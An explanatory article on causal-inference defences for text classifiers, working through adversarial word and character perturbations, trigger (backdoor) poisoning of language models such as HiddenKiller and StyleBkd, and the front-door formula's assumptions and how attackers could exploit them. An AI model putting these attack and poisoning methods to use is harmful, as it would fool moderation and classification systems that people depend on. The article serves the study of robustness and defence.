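# Causal inference defences against adversarial perturbation of text classifiers

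## Adversarial changes to text and the idea of an intervention

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and systems that flag abusive posts or sort film reviews into positive and negative. Developers train classifiers on correctly labelled texts, from which they learn whatever features of the wording correlate with each label. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input text that causes a wrong prediction, even though a human reader would still give the text the same correct label. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that tries to distinguish effects from mere correlations. A few research groups have used it to build classifiers that are harder to fool, on the theory that a classifier should predict from the effect of a text on its label rather than from every correlation in the training data.

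Adversarial changes to text predate modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces adversarial examples against spam filters back to 2004. Content moderation has the same problem, since people who post abuse have reason to look for wording that filters miss.

### How an attacker changes a text

A working classifier labels the invented review "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful and I enjoyed every minute" as positive. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) distinguishes attacks on characters, words and whole sentences, any of which could be used on this review.

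| Level | What the attacker does | Altered review |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Inserts, flips, swaps or removes letters | The plot is thin, but the acting is wonedrful and I enjoyd every minute. |
| Word | Inserts, replaces or removes words | The plot is slight, but the acting is superb and I relished every minute. |
| Sentence | Rewrites the sentence | I enjoyed every minute of it, thin plot and all, because the acting is so wonderful. |

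A human reader would call all of these positive. If the classifier outputs "negative" for any of them, the attacker has won.

In real cases, the change can be even smaller. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, attacked classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews. One reviewer complained of having finally "found" a movie worse than another, and the classifier correctly labelled the review negative. Replacing "found" with "discovered" changed the label to positive. The attack allowed at most eight replacements for each word, drawn from a map of word meanings that keeps opposites far apart, and used a language model to exclude replacements that made the text implausible. Even with these limits, the median review had 10^31 permitted versions. This was too many to try, so the attack kept a pool of 60 altered versions and changed and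 recombined them over 40 rounds.

Making the classifier treat similar words as the same word is a poor defence, because chains of similar words can connect words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that if each word merges with its neighbours, and those with theirs, 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary end up in a single group that contains "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

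The condition that the correct label stays the same is hard to meet in text because a word can't be altered imperceptibly the way a pixel can. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) writes the condition as G(x, x̃) ≤ ε, where x is the original text, x̃ the altered one, G a proxy for the distance between them and ε the largest distance that still counts as imperceptible. Such proxies can miss changes in meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that 56.5% of one set of attacks changed what the sentence meant, and therefore restricts itself to character changes, though a single letter can also turn one word into another. A classifier that changes its output when the meaning has changed has made no mistake, so some published attack figures probably overstate the weakness. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) accordingly requires tests to check meaning, fluency and the validity of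 the change as well as the label.

### Trigger attacks

In a trigger attack, the attacker acts earlier, poisoning a model during training so that a chosen word, phrase, syntax or style later forces a chosen label. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) describe the usual sequence in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*. The attacker inserts the trigger into some ordinary training texts and changes their labels to the target, say "positive". The attacker then trains a model on the altered and unaltered texts together and uploads it to a public repository. Someone else downloads the model and fine-tunes it on their own clean data. Because the trigger rarely appears in normal text, the model seems to work normally until the attacker submits a text that contains it.

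The trigger can be a rare string such as "cf", but subtler ones are hard to spot. An attack called HiddenKiller paraphrases texts into an unusual sentence structure that opens with a subordinate clause. Another, StyleBkd, rewrites them in the style of the Bible or of poetry. Chapagain and colleagues tested both on a standard set of film-review sentences, using a model whose only defence was further training on clean data. The model labelled 41.73% of negative sentences as positive under the syntax trigger and 35.37% under the style trigger. Checking only its accuracy on normal sentences would not have revealed this, because that accuracy was about 92% in each case.

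Vassilev and colleagues point out that trigger attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data. An attacker who perturbs a text at test time controls only that text, and has to find a weakness the classifier already has. A defence's success against one kind of attack is therefore little evidence that it works against the other. For example, removing a planted link between "cf" and the label "positive" does not help a classifier that makes mistakes when a text contains "discovered".

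Security researchers call these backdoor attacks. Causal inference has a "back-door path", which means something else, so "trigger attack" is the safer name.

### Counting successes

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 of the 100 texts in a test set before any attack, giving it a clean accuracy of 90%. An attacker then swaps words in those 90 texts and changes the classifier's label for 54 of them. The classifier still labels 36 of the 100 texts correctly, so its robust accuracy under this attack is 36%. The attack success rate is 54 out of 90, or 60%. Robust accuracy counts the ten texts that the classifier originally got wrong as errors, but the attack success rate excludes them. The two figures therefore do not add up to 100%, which is easy to overlook when comparing papers.

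Robust accuracy also depends on how hard the attacker tried. A better search might have flipped 60 texts. Certified accuracy removes that dependence: it counts only the texts for which a proof shows that no change in a defined set can produce a wrong label. If the proof goes through for 25 of the 100 texts, certified accuracy is 25%. The number of texts that would survive every permitted change then lies somewhere between 25 and 36. Jia and colleagues use the two measures in just this way, as a floor and a ceiling, and their results on 1,000 IMDB reviews show how far apart these can be for one type of neural network:

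| Training method | Accuracy under attack (ceiling) | Certified accuracy (floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Extra training reviews with random word swaps | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Training against a computed worst case | 75.0% | 74.2% |

In the middle row, the extra reviews seem to have helped, but the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to a third. The result in the bottom row leaves little doubt, but clean accuracy was lower (81%, against 89% with ordinary training). Its guarantee covers only the permitted word swaps, not typos or paraphrases.

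For trigger attacks, *Backdoor Learning* (2020) defines the success rate slightly differently, as the share of test samples containing the trigger for which the model outputs the attacker's target label. If 50 of the 100 texts are negative, and the model labels 48 of those positive once the trigger is added, the rate is 96%, while clean accuracy can stay at 90%.

### Confounders and the do-operator

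A classifier that is right 89% of the time can still fail when a word is replaced with a synonym. One explanation is that it has learned correlations that have little to do with what the review says. Causal graphs make this idea precise. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may affect the second. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules the effect out.

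*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from film reviews. Professional reviewers use more jargon than amateurs and are also harsher, so jargon predicts a negative label even if it has no effect on the verdict. In the causal graph, the kind of reviewer (N) has an arrow into the text (X) and another into the label (Y). This makes N a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even where neither affects the other. The resulting correlation between jargon and negative labels is spurious, meaning that it does not come from the jargon's effect on the label.

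(Zhao and colleagues put the jargon itself into N, along with other features of style. Strictly speaking the common cause is the reviewer, and jargon is the trace the reviewer leaves in the text. An attacker can edit the trace but not the reviewer.)

The same pattern causes errors without an attacker. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) describe a classifier that infers diagnoses from medical notes gathered at several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, so formatting markers predict the diagnosis. The classifier's accuracy drops when it is used at a new hospital.

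An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable X to the value x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer influence it. In the causal graph, this removes every arrow into X. A hypothetical example shows the difference this makes. Professionals write 200 of 1,000 reviews and amateurs write the other 800. Professionals pan 70% of films and amateurs 40%, whether or not the review uses jargon.

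| Reviewer | With jargon | Of these, negative | Without jargon | Of these, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 160 | 112 | 40 | 28 |
| Amateur | 80 | 32 | 720 | 288 |

Of the 240 reviews with jargon, 144 are negative, which is 60%. Of the 760 without it, 316 are negative, about 42%. These are values of P(y | x), the probability of the label given that one *sees* a text of this kind. If an editor inserted jargon into all 1,000 reviews and left every verdict alone, 460 reviews, or 46%, would be negative. The number would be the same if the editor instead removed all the jargon. These are values of P(y | do(x)), and they are equal because jargon does not affect the verdict.

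No editor is necessary if the data record who wrote each review. Back-door adjustment gets the same answer from the table:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₙ P(y | x, n) P(n)

In words: take the probability of the label for each kind of reviewer separately, then average, weighting each kind by its share of all reviewers. That gives 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.46. Ordinary prediction uses the same ingredients with one change:

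P(y | x) = Σₙ P(y | x, n) P(n | x)

Here the weights are the shares *among reviews that look like x*. Two thirds of the reviews with jargon come from professionals, so the result rises to 0.60. Observing x gives a different result from intervening to set x only because P(n | x) differs from P(n).

Back-door adjustment is named after back-door paths in the graph, which are paths between X and Y that start with an arrow into X, such as X ← N → Y. According to *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, the adjustment formula requires that the variables in N block every such path and that none of them be an effect of X. The data must also contain N, a requirement that is hard to satisfy when N is something like "style". If the confounder hasn't been measured, front-door adjustment can sometimes estimate the effect through a mediator, a variable through which X affects Y.

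A more basic assumption is also involved, that the text causes the label. Feder and colleagues observe that this is true in content moderation, but in the hospital case the diagnosis comes first and shapes the notes. It is therefore strange to speak of "the effect of the text on its label" in the hospital case.

### Two kinds of back door

In security, a backdoor is a hidden entrance that someone builds into a model. It can create what causal inference calls a back-door path, a feature of a causal graph that is usually not deliberate. *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies trigger attacks on image classifiers and represents the attack as a variable B. The attacker adds a pattern to the image (B → X) and changes the label (B → Y), which opens the back-door path X ← B → Y. Back-door adjustment would mean averaging over poisoned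 and clean images, but the defender does not know which images are poisoned. Because B is unmeasured, the adjustment formula cannot be used, so Zhang and colleagues built a different kind of defence.

Spelling does not settle which meaning an author intends, since Zhang and colleagues write "backdoor" for both the causal inference term and the security term. "Front-door" and "backdoor" are not opposites in titles like *Causality Based Front-door Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Language Models*, where the first comes from causal inference and the second from security.

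### What causal defences hope for

Zhao and colleagues argue that ordinary training, which fits P(y | x), makes a model depend on surface features such as jargon, because they help reduce the training error and are often easier to extract than content. An attacker can then add jargon to a positive review and get a negative label. In the made-up numbers above, adding jargon raises the estimated chance of a negative verdict from 42% to 60%, past the 50% threshold at which a classifier would switch its output. Under a model of P(y | do(x)), the estimate stays at 46% with or without the jargon because the model ignores the confounded route, which leaves the attacker less to exploit.

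This argument holds only to the extent that adversarial weakness comes from confounding. That is a hypothesis, which Zhao and colleagues support partly by analogy with people, who reason causally and are hard to fool in this way. In the example of "found" and "discovered", reviewers who write "discovered" may tend to be kinder, which would be a confounder to adjust for. But the model may instead have seen too few sentences of that form to handle the word properly, in which case there is nothing to adjust for. Misspellings are harder still for a causal defence. An attacker who changes "wonderful" to "wonedrful" damages the word that expresses the reviewer's verdict, and this damage acts through the causal path from text to label, which the defence deliberately leaves open.

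## How the front-door formula recovers an effect through a mediator

A classifier that predicts from P(y | do(x)) has to estimate it, which is impossible from texts and labels alone. Suppose that half of all reviews contain jargon, and that 64% of these are negative, against 36% of the rest. If jargon itself makes verdicts harsher and there is no confounder, putting jargon into every review would make 64% of them negative. But if jargon does nothing, and one type of reviewer both uses it and dislikes more films, half of the reviews would be negative whatever anyone did to the jargon. Both explanations fit the same texts and labels, so collecting more data of this kind would not help. P(y | do(x)) is therefore not identifiable from X and Y, meaning that the distribution of the observed variables does not determine it. Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022) state the same result for image classifiers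 in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*.

Back-door adjustment deals with confounding by measuring the confounder, whereas front-door adjustment measures a mediator. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1995) set out conditions under which a mediator is enough to recover the effect in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*. In his example, smoking affects lung cancer through tar in the lungs, which is the mediator, and an unobserved gene might cause both the cancer and a craving for nicotine.

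### Pearl's three conditions

In the simplest causal graph of this kind, X affects Y only through a mediator M (X → M → Y), and a hidden confounder U affects both X and Y (X ← U → Y). The conditions are:

- M carries all of X's effect on Y, so every chain of arrows from X to Y passes through M.
- No open back-door path runs from X to M.
- X blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

A path is open if correlation can travel along it. Holding a variable fixed, by comparing only cases where it has the same value, usually blocks any path through it. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point to. A collider blocks the path by itself, and holding it fixed *opens* the path. For example, talent and family connections may both help actors get parts, but this does not make the two correlated in the general population. But among actors who got a part, those without connections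 probably have more talent.

The graph above meets all three conditions. The only back-door path from X to M is X ← U → Y ← M, which is closed because Y is a collider. The only back-door path from M to Y is M ← X ← U → Y, which is open until X is held fixed. Pearl writes that there is "no back-door path" between X and M. Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, add the word "open", which is more accurate because Pearl's graph does contain such a path. They also prove that, of the three conditions, the formula strictly requires only that M carry the whole effect.

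### Deriving the formula

The derivation splits the effect of X on Y into the effect of X on M and the effect of M on Y, both of which can be estimated from the data.

*From X to M.* No open back-door path connects these variables, so their correlation is entirely due to X's effect. Seeing x and setting x therefore give the same result:

P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x)

*From M to Y.* Here a plain comparison would mislead, because the path M ← X ← U → Y is open. U is hidden, but X lies on the path and the data contain it. Back-door adjustment therefore works with X in the role of the measured variable:

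P(y | do(m)) = Σₓ' P(y | m, x') P(x')

X is a link in the chain that connects M to the hidden common cause, and blocking the chain at any link is enough. This differs from the earlier example, where the type of reviewer was itself a common cause of jargon and verdict. The weights are P(x'), the share of each value of X in the whole data set, because X comes before M and does not change when M is set from outside.

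*Joining the two.* Setting X to x produces each value of M with probability P(m | x), and each value of M then produces the label with probability P(y | do(m)). Since M carries the whole effect, nothing else needs to be added:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ' P(y | m, x') P(x')

This is the front-door formula. Every term on the right-hand side is an ordinary probability that we can estimate from records of X, M and Y. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes the method as making successive back-door adjustments and chaining their results together.

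The prime in x' distinguishes two uses of X. The plain x is the value that someone sets, and it affects only which m results. The formula uses x' to measure the effect of M on Y, and x' ranges over every value of X in the data, whichever one is set. Using x in both places would undo the adjustment, because Σₘ P(m | x) P(y | m, x) equals P(y | x), the ordinary prediction.

This derivation involves an intervention on M, which is hard to imagine when M is something like the criticism stated in a review, since it is unclear how anyone could set that without rewriting the review. *Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions* (2026) derives the same formula without defining any intervention on the mediator, so the formula does not depend on being able to carry one out.

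### How U drops out

It may still seem suspicious that a formula can correct for a variable that nobody has measured. The algebra shows how. If U were visible, the effect would be

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σᵤ P(y | m, u) P(u)

Pearl starts from this expression and eliminates u, as does one of the proofs in *Causal effects of intervening variables in settings with unmeasured confounding* (2023), with slightly different notation. The graph provides two facts for the purpose. Once M and U are known, X gives no further information about Y. And once X is known, M gives no further information about U. Together they imply that

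P(y | m, x') = Σᵤ P(y | m, u) P(u | x')

So the reviews with a given x' already contain an average over the hidden types, but with the wrong weights: P(u | x'), the mix of types among those reviews, where the correct weights are P(u), the mix among all reviews. Averaging over x' repairs this, because the groups together make up the whole population:

Σₓ' P(u | x') P(x') = P(u)

The formula averages over U without identifying anyone's type. It needs only groups of reviews in which the types occur in different proportions, and the size of each group.

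### A worked example

Take 1,000 invented reviews. Half of the reviewers are of a severe type (U = 1) and half are not (U = 0), but nobody has recorded which is which. Severe reviewers use jargon (X = 1) 80% of the time and the others 20% of the time. Technical vocabulary makes faults easier to name, so 60% of reviews with jargon state a criticism (M = 1), compared with 40% of those without. Each reviewer then gives the film a star rating, which becomes the label. The probability of a negative label (Y = 1) is

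P(Y = 1 | M, U) = 0.1 + 0.5M + 0.3U

A stated criticism therefore adds 50 percentage points, and a severe reviewer adds 30. Jargon affects the verdict here, but only through the criticism, whereas it had no effect in the earlier example of professionals and amateurs.

An analyst who cannot see U has the following data:

| Jargon | Criticism | Reviews | Negative | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
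| Yes | Yes | 300 | 252 | 0.84 |
| Yes | No | 200 | 68 | 0.34 |
| No | Yes | 200 | 132 | 0.66 |
| No | No | 300 | 48 | 0.16 |

Of the 500 reviews with jargon, 320 (0.64) are negative, compared with 180 (0.36) of the 500 without it. As shown above, two opposite explanations could account for these figures when only X and Y were available.

The example is invented, so we can calculate the true effect directly. Suppose a magazine orders all its reviewers to use jargon. Half of them are still severe, and 60% of the reviews state a criticism, so the share of negative labels is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the magazine bans jargon instead, the share is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45. Jargon therefore adds 10 percentage points, while the raw difference was 28. The other 18 points arise because severe reviewers use jargon more often.

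The front-door formula must recover 0.55 and 0.45 from the table alone. We can find the effect of jargon on criticism by counting. Of the 500 reviews with jargon, 300 contain a criticism (0.6), compared with 200 of the 500 without jargon (0.4).

For the effect of criticism on the label, the formula averages over both values of jargon, each of which has a weight of 0.5:

- With criticism: 0.84 × 0.5 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.75
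- Without criticism: 0.34 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.25

The difference of 50 points equals the effect in the equation that generated the labels. A plain comparison would have overstated the effect as almost 54 points (0.768 minus 0.232), because reviews that state a criticism are more likely to come from severe reviewers.

Chaining the two effects gives:

- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55
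- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45

These match the true values, and the calculation doesn't involve U. Using x instead of x' would give 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.34 = 0.64 for reviews with jargon, the same as the raw figure.

The front-door correction can also reverse the direction of an apparent effect. In *Methods for Causal Inference*, a lecture course at the University of Edinburgh, Khamseh works through invented smoking data in which about 15% of smokers and 90% of non-smokers have cancer. The front-door formula gives a cancer rate of 54.75% if everyone smoked and 50.25% if nobody did, so smoking is harmful in this example.

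### Why a classifier might want the adjusted figure

Within the population of 1,000 reviews, the raw figures are better predictions than the adjusted ones. If all one knows about a review is that it contains jargon, 0.64 is the right estimate, because jargon is evidence about who wrote it. The adjusted figure becomes useful when jargon is no longer reliable evidence of authorship.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Robust Causal Representation Learning*, explain this for text classifiers. The ordinary prediction P(y | x) depends on P(u | x), the mix of hidden types among texts that look like x, which can differ from one source of texts to another. P(y | do(x)) depends on P(u), which stays the same if only writing habits change. In the example, a second website might have the reverse habits, with 20% of severe reviewers and 80% of the others using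 jargon. On that site 46% of reviews with jargon and 54% of those without it are negative, so a classifier trained on the first site would have learned the opposite association, though the interventional values are still 0.55 and 0.45.

That change in who writes what involves no attacker, but an attacker who adds jargon to a single review, as in the earlier example, exploits the same weakness. If the review states a criticism, the added jargon raises an ordinary classifier's estimate of a negative label from 0.66 to 0.84, while the inner sum of the front-door formula stays at 0.75. Hiding the criticism, however, lowers that sum to 0.25.

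### What each term becomes in a classifier

With two binary features, every term in the formula can be calculated from a table of counts. Real text has far too many possible values for that, so each term needs a model or a sampling procedure.

*P(m | x) becomes an encoder or a rewriter.* An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, ideally ones that represent its meaning. A rewriter is a language model that produces a new version of the text. *Causality Based Front-door Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Language Models* uses a rewriter against trigger attacks. *Causal Prompting* instead carries out the adjustment through prompts to a large language model. Many encoders give one m for each text, so the outer sum has a single term. A rewriter can produce several versions of the same text, and the classifier then averages over them.

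*P(y | m, x') becomes a predictor with two inputs.* It takes the mediator m from the text that needs a label and another text x' from the training data, and outputs a probability for each label. This is the hardest part to build because each m in the training data comes with its own text and label, and nobody has labelled the combination of one review's meaning with another review's wording.

Designers have therefore had to decide what such a combination should be. *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2022) uses a technique already available for images, in which a style-transfer network redraws the content of one picture in the style of another. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. Mao and colleagues, also working with images, give their predictor a deep representation of the picture to be classified and a handful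 of small patches from another picture, which show colour and texture but not overall shape. This is meant to teach the predictor to get superficial features from the patches and everything else from the representation. Yu and colleagues adapt this to text by cutting each text into ten consecutive pieces and averaging the word representations within each piece.

The division of labour matters because averaging over x' can only remove what the predictor takes from x'. If the predictor gets its information about jargon from m, it will give much the same output for every x', and averaging will change little. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method reverts to ordinary training when the mediator picks up spurious features. They present this as reassuring because the method should then do no worse than ordinary training. It is less reassuring for a defence, because the system would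 offer no extra protection but look the same from outside.

*A random sample of training texts approximates P(x').* The exact sum would require running the predictor once for every text in the training set. A Monte Carlo estimate takes much less computation because it averages over only a random sample. Take the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful and I enjoyed every minute". The encoder computes m, and the program draws three training reviews at random. Suppose the predictor, given m with each of these reviews in turn, outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.16 for a negative label. The estimate is their average, 0.17, so the label is positive.

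Nguyen and colleagues use three. Mao and colleagues draw 10 representations of each image and 256 other images for each representation, or 2,560 runs of the predictor for one label. They found that the sample generally needs to be larger than the number of categories to help much. Meeting that requirement would take little computation for a text classifier with two labels, but it might take a lot for one that sorts texts into hundreds of topics.

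Both groups measured how much the averaging contributes. Neither tested text, and most of their tests changed the source, style or background of images, with no attacker searching for a weakness. Mao and colleagues compared their full procedure with a single draw from the same trained model. On handwritten digits whose background colours no longer matched those in training, averaging raised accuracy from 38.8% to 51.4%. On digits whose colours did match, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 82.9%, as expected of a method that discards a useful correlation. On photographs of birds against unfamiliar backgrounds, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 77.9% with no such drop. In the test closest to an attack, which used photographs with backgrounds chosen to mislead a classifier, averaging added one percentage point or less. On a mixture of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Nguyen and colleagues got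 84.8% accuracy without the formula, 84.9% when they used it only in training, and 86.8% when they also used it for prediction.

The benefit seems to come mostly from averaging at prediction time. That fits the theory, but averaging several predictions often improves accuracy for reasons unrelated to confounding, so these gains are weak evidence that the networks estimated a causal effect. Mao and colleagues qualify the label "front-door" because their representation is not exactly a mediator, since it stands in for both the image and the causal factors within it. They instead derive a formula of the same form by splitting the image into causal and spurious parts and applying back-door adjustment to the spurious part. A classifier can therefore have an encoder, a two-input predictor and a random sample of training examples without meeting Pearl's conditions.

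## What the formula assumes and what an attacker does to each assumption

The front-door formula gives an answer for any table with columns for X, M and Y, but whether that answer is the effect of X on Y depends on how the data were generated, which the table does not record. Economists and statisticians have derived or simulated what happens when the assumptions fail. None of them tested an attack on a text classifier, so the points below about attackers are deductions from the formula.

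### Effects that bypass the mediator

Pearl's first condition, full mediation, fails when the label depends on phrasing and M records only content. Suppose a moderation system summarises each post in neutral language and uses the summary as M. "That clown of a minister has lied again" becomes "The minister has made another false statement". A human moderator would call the post abusive because of the word "clown", which the summary omits.

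The worked example with 1,000 reviews shows what the formula does with such an effect. There, jargon made a negative label 10 percentage points more likely, entirely by way of stated criticism. Suppose that jargon now also adds 10 points directly:

P(Y = 1 | X, M, U) = 0.1 + 0.1X + 0.5M + 0.3U

The true effect is then 20 points (0.65 against 0.45), but the front-door formula still gives 10 (0.60 against 0.50). The direct effect enters the calculation only through x', and averaging over x' gives every text the same share of it. Bellemare and Bloem (2020), in *The Paper of How*, found the same kind of loss in a simulation where two mediators each carried half of a total effect of 0.500. When they left one mediator out, the estimate was 0.246. If the whole effect bypasses M, a case Wu and Robeva use in a proof, the formula returns P(y), the overall frequency of the label, for every text.

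The formula treats any association between wording and label that does not pass through M as confounding. This is correct for jargon that only indicates who wrote the review, but not for insults. An attacker whose posts get blocked for what they assert can drop the assertion and convey the abuse through tone. A moderator would still remove the post, but a classifier that followed the formula exactly would average out the tone, which is the only remaining evidence of abuse.

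### A hidden cause of the mediator

Pearl's other two conditions rule out a hidden variable that affects both the mediator and the label. In the worked example, the reviewer's severity affected the use of jargon and the star rating, but affected criticism only by way of jargon. That is hard to believe, because severe reviewers probably state more criticisms however they write. Suppose instead that

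P(M = 1 | X, U) = 0.2 + 0.2X + 0.4U

and that everything else is as it was in the original example. The analyst, who still cannot see U, has these data:

| Jargon | Criticism | Reviews | Negative | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 360 | 312 | 0.867 |
| Yes | No | 140 | 38 | 0.271 |
| No | Yes | 140 | 102 | 0.729 |
| No | No | 360 | 48 | 0.133 |

For either type of reviewer, jargon still makes a criticism 20 percentage points more likely, and a criticism still makes a negative label 50 percentage points more likely, so the true effect is still 0.10. The raw difference has grown to 0.40, because 350 of the 500 reviews with jargon are negative, compared with 150 of the 500 without it.

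The front-door estimate now goes wrong at both steps. The frequency of criticism is 0.28 without jargon and 0.72 with it, but this 44-point difference mixes jargon's effect with the habits of severe reviewers. Averaging over jargon then gives a negative share of 0.798 with a criticism and 0.202 without, a difference of almost 60 points. The estimate is 0.44 × 0.595, or about 0.26, more than twice the true effect.

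The front-door estimate isn't guaranteed to be closer to the truth than the raw figure. Bellemare and Bloem ran 1,000 simulations with a true effect of 0.25, in which the hidden variable affected X and Y with a strength of 0.5 and the mediator with a strength from 0 to 2. The front-door estimate was less biased than a plain regression when the mediator was weakly confounded, about as biased at a strength of 1, and more biased beyond that. Because the hidden variable is unobserved, an analyst cannot tell from the data which case applies.

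An attacker who can add training data can create a hidden cause of this kind. For example, a campaign that floods a site with one-star reviews, all raising the same minor complaint, causes both the complaint and the rating. An attacker who only alters a single text after training cannot do this.

Many text classifiers avoid the problem because a program computes M from the text alone. The reviewer's severity can then affect M only through the text, as the conditions require. But computing M this way makes the positivity assumption hard to satisfy.

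### Combinations that never occur

The formula uses P(y | m, x') for pairs in which m comes from one text and x' is another. Positivity requires that such pairs can occur in the data, which *An expanded version of the front door criterion* (2024) writes as P(x, m) > 0. With an ordinary encoder, M is a fixed function of X, so each text occurs with exactly one value of M. If 1,000 reviews have 1,000 different representations, only 1,000 of the million possible pairs occur. For the other 999,000, P(y | m, x') is undefined because it conditions on an event of probability zero. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) raises this problem for causal formulas in general.

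If anyone who has the text can compute M, a column for M adds nothing to the data, and X and Y alone do not determine the effect. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) gives a procedure for removing such variables from a causal graph while preserving whether an effect is identifiable. Removing M from Pearl's graph leaves X and Y with a hidden common cause, which is the problem the mediator was supposed to solve.

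A neural network will still output a probability for a pair it has never seen, but that probability is an extrapolation that cannot be checked against the data. Bellemare and Bloem give an example from an experiment with rice farmers in Mali. Some farmers received free fertiliser (X), in either a half or a full amount (M), and the others received none, so no treated farmer had an amount of zero. The experiment showed that free fertiliser raised the share of farmers using any fertiliser by about 0.64. A front-door regression that controlled for X, as the formula prescribes, estimated the effect at 0.009, probably because it could learn about amounts only by comparing half with full, and farmers with either amount use fertiliser.

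Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish deterministic violations, where a combination cannot occur, from stochastic ones, where it could occur but is missing from the sample. More data can fix only stochastic violations. For deterministic ones, *Positivity* lists three options: study a different population, estimate a different quantity, or rely on a parametric model to fill the gap. A classifier with a fixed encoder relies on a parametric model, usually without anyone having chosen to do so.

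### How far sampling the mediator helps

If the rewriter produces a different paraphrase each time, M is no longer a fixed function of X, but this helps little. Ten paraphrases of each of 1,000 reviews give 10,000 values of M, each paired only with the review it came from. That covers 10,000 of the 10 million possible pairs, the same one in a thousand as with one paraphrase per review. No plausible number of samples would make the rewriter paraphrase a complaint about a horror film as praise for a musical.

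Overlap improves if M is coarse, for example a one-line verdict that thousands of reviews share. But a coarse mediator leaves out more of what affects the label, so full mediation fails. A fine-grained mediator retains more of that information but has worse overlap. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) adds that the probabilities of high-dimensional mediators are hard to estimate.

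Researchers who estimate the effects of wording by back-door adjustment face a similar conflict. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) ask whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. They can't remove confounding by adjusting for the whole text, because the text determines whether the email is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is always 0 or 1. Instead, they train a language model to predict the response time twice, once as if the email were polite and once as if it were rude, and adjust for only those two predictions. This discards details that indicate politeness but have no other bearing on the reply.

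*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) quantifies the conflict. Let R be the lowest error rate any program could achieve when predicting a two-valued feature from a representation of the text. Both values can have a probability of at least α in at most a share R/α of texts, because each such text contributes at least α to the error. The same argument applies when the feature is a two-valued mediator M and the representation is whatever the predictor sees of x'. If a program can recover M from that input with 1% error, both values of M have a probability of at least 0.1 in at most 10% of texts. With a fixed encoder and the full text, R is zero and there is no overlap.

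Neubrander and colleagues restore overlap by deleting or masking the words that define the feature, such as "loved" and "hated", before they build the representation. The patches and averaged word representations that Mao, Yu and their colleagues use for x' have a similar effect, because a text's meaning is hard to recover from them. But a degraded x' may no longer contain enough information about the confounder to block the path from M back to the label.

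Sampling also brings out a problem that more overlap would not solve. In the training data, a person labelled review x', and a program produced the paraphrase m from x' alone. The paraphrase cannot have affected the label. Once x' is known, m therefore gives no further information about y, so P(y | m, x') = P(y | x'), and the formula becomes

Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ' P(y | x') P(x') = P(y)

The exact formula gives every text the same answer, as in Wu and Robeva's extreme case, because the annotator never read the paraphrase and so none of the text's effect on the annotator passes through it. A classifier that predicts well with a machine-made mediator is therefore not computing the exact formula. Its predictor must be using the mediator m, perhaps because it gets too little information from x' to predict the label.

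Designers can reply that M stands for the reader's understanding, which does affect the label. That is a reasonable aim, but Pearl's theorem then applies to that understanding, which the encoder or rewriter measures only imperfectly.

An attacker can exploit the positivity assumption. Chen and Darwiche prove that, where X can affect Y, the effect is not identifiable unless every value of X has a positive probability. A review containing "wonedrful" may have had almost no chance of appearing in the training data, and an attacker searches for the unfamiliar texts on which the model extrapolates badly.

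### Labels that came before the text

The formula also assumes that the text affects the label. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) sorts language tasks by whether the text or the label came first when people produced the data. If annotators read a text and then label it, the text causes the label, and the task is *causal*. Sentiment classification of reviews is *anticausal* in this scheme, because the reviewer's opinion comes first and causes the text.

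In an anticausal task, P(y | do(x)) is just P(y). An editor who rewrites a review does not change what the reviewer thought of the film. If half of all reviewers disliked what they saw, the interventional probability of a negative label is 0.5 whatever the review says, which is correct but useless for prediction. If a supposedly causal classifier predicts star ratings accurately, and the ratings reflect opinions reviewers held before writing, its accuracy is evidence that it estimates something other than P(y | do(x)).

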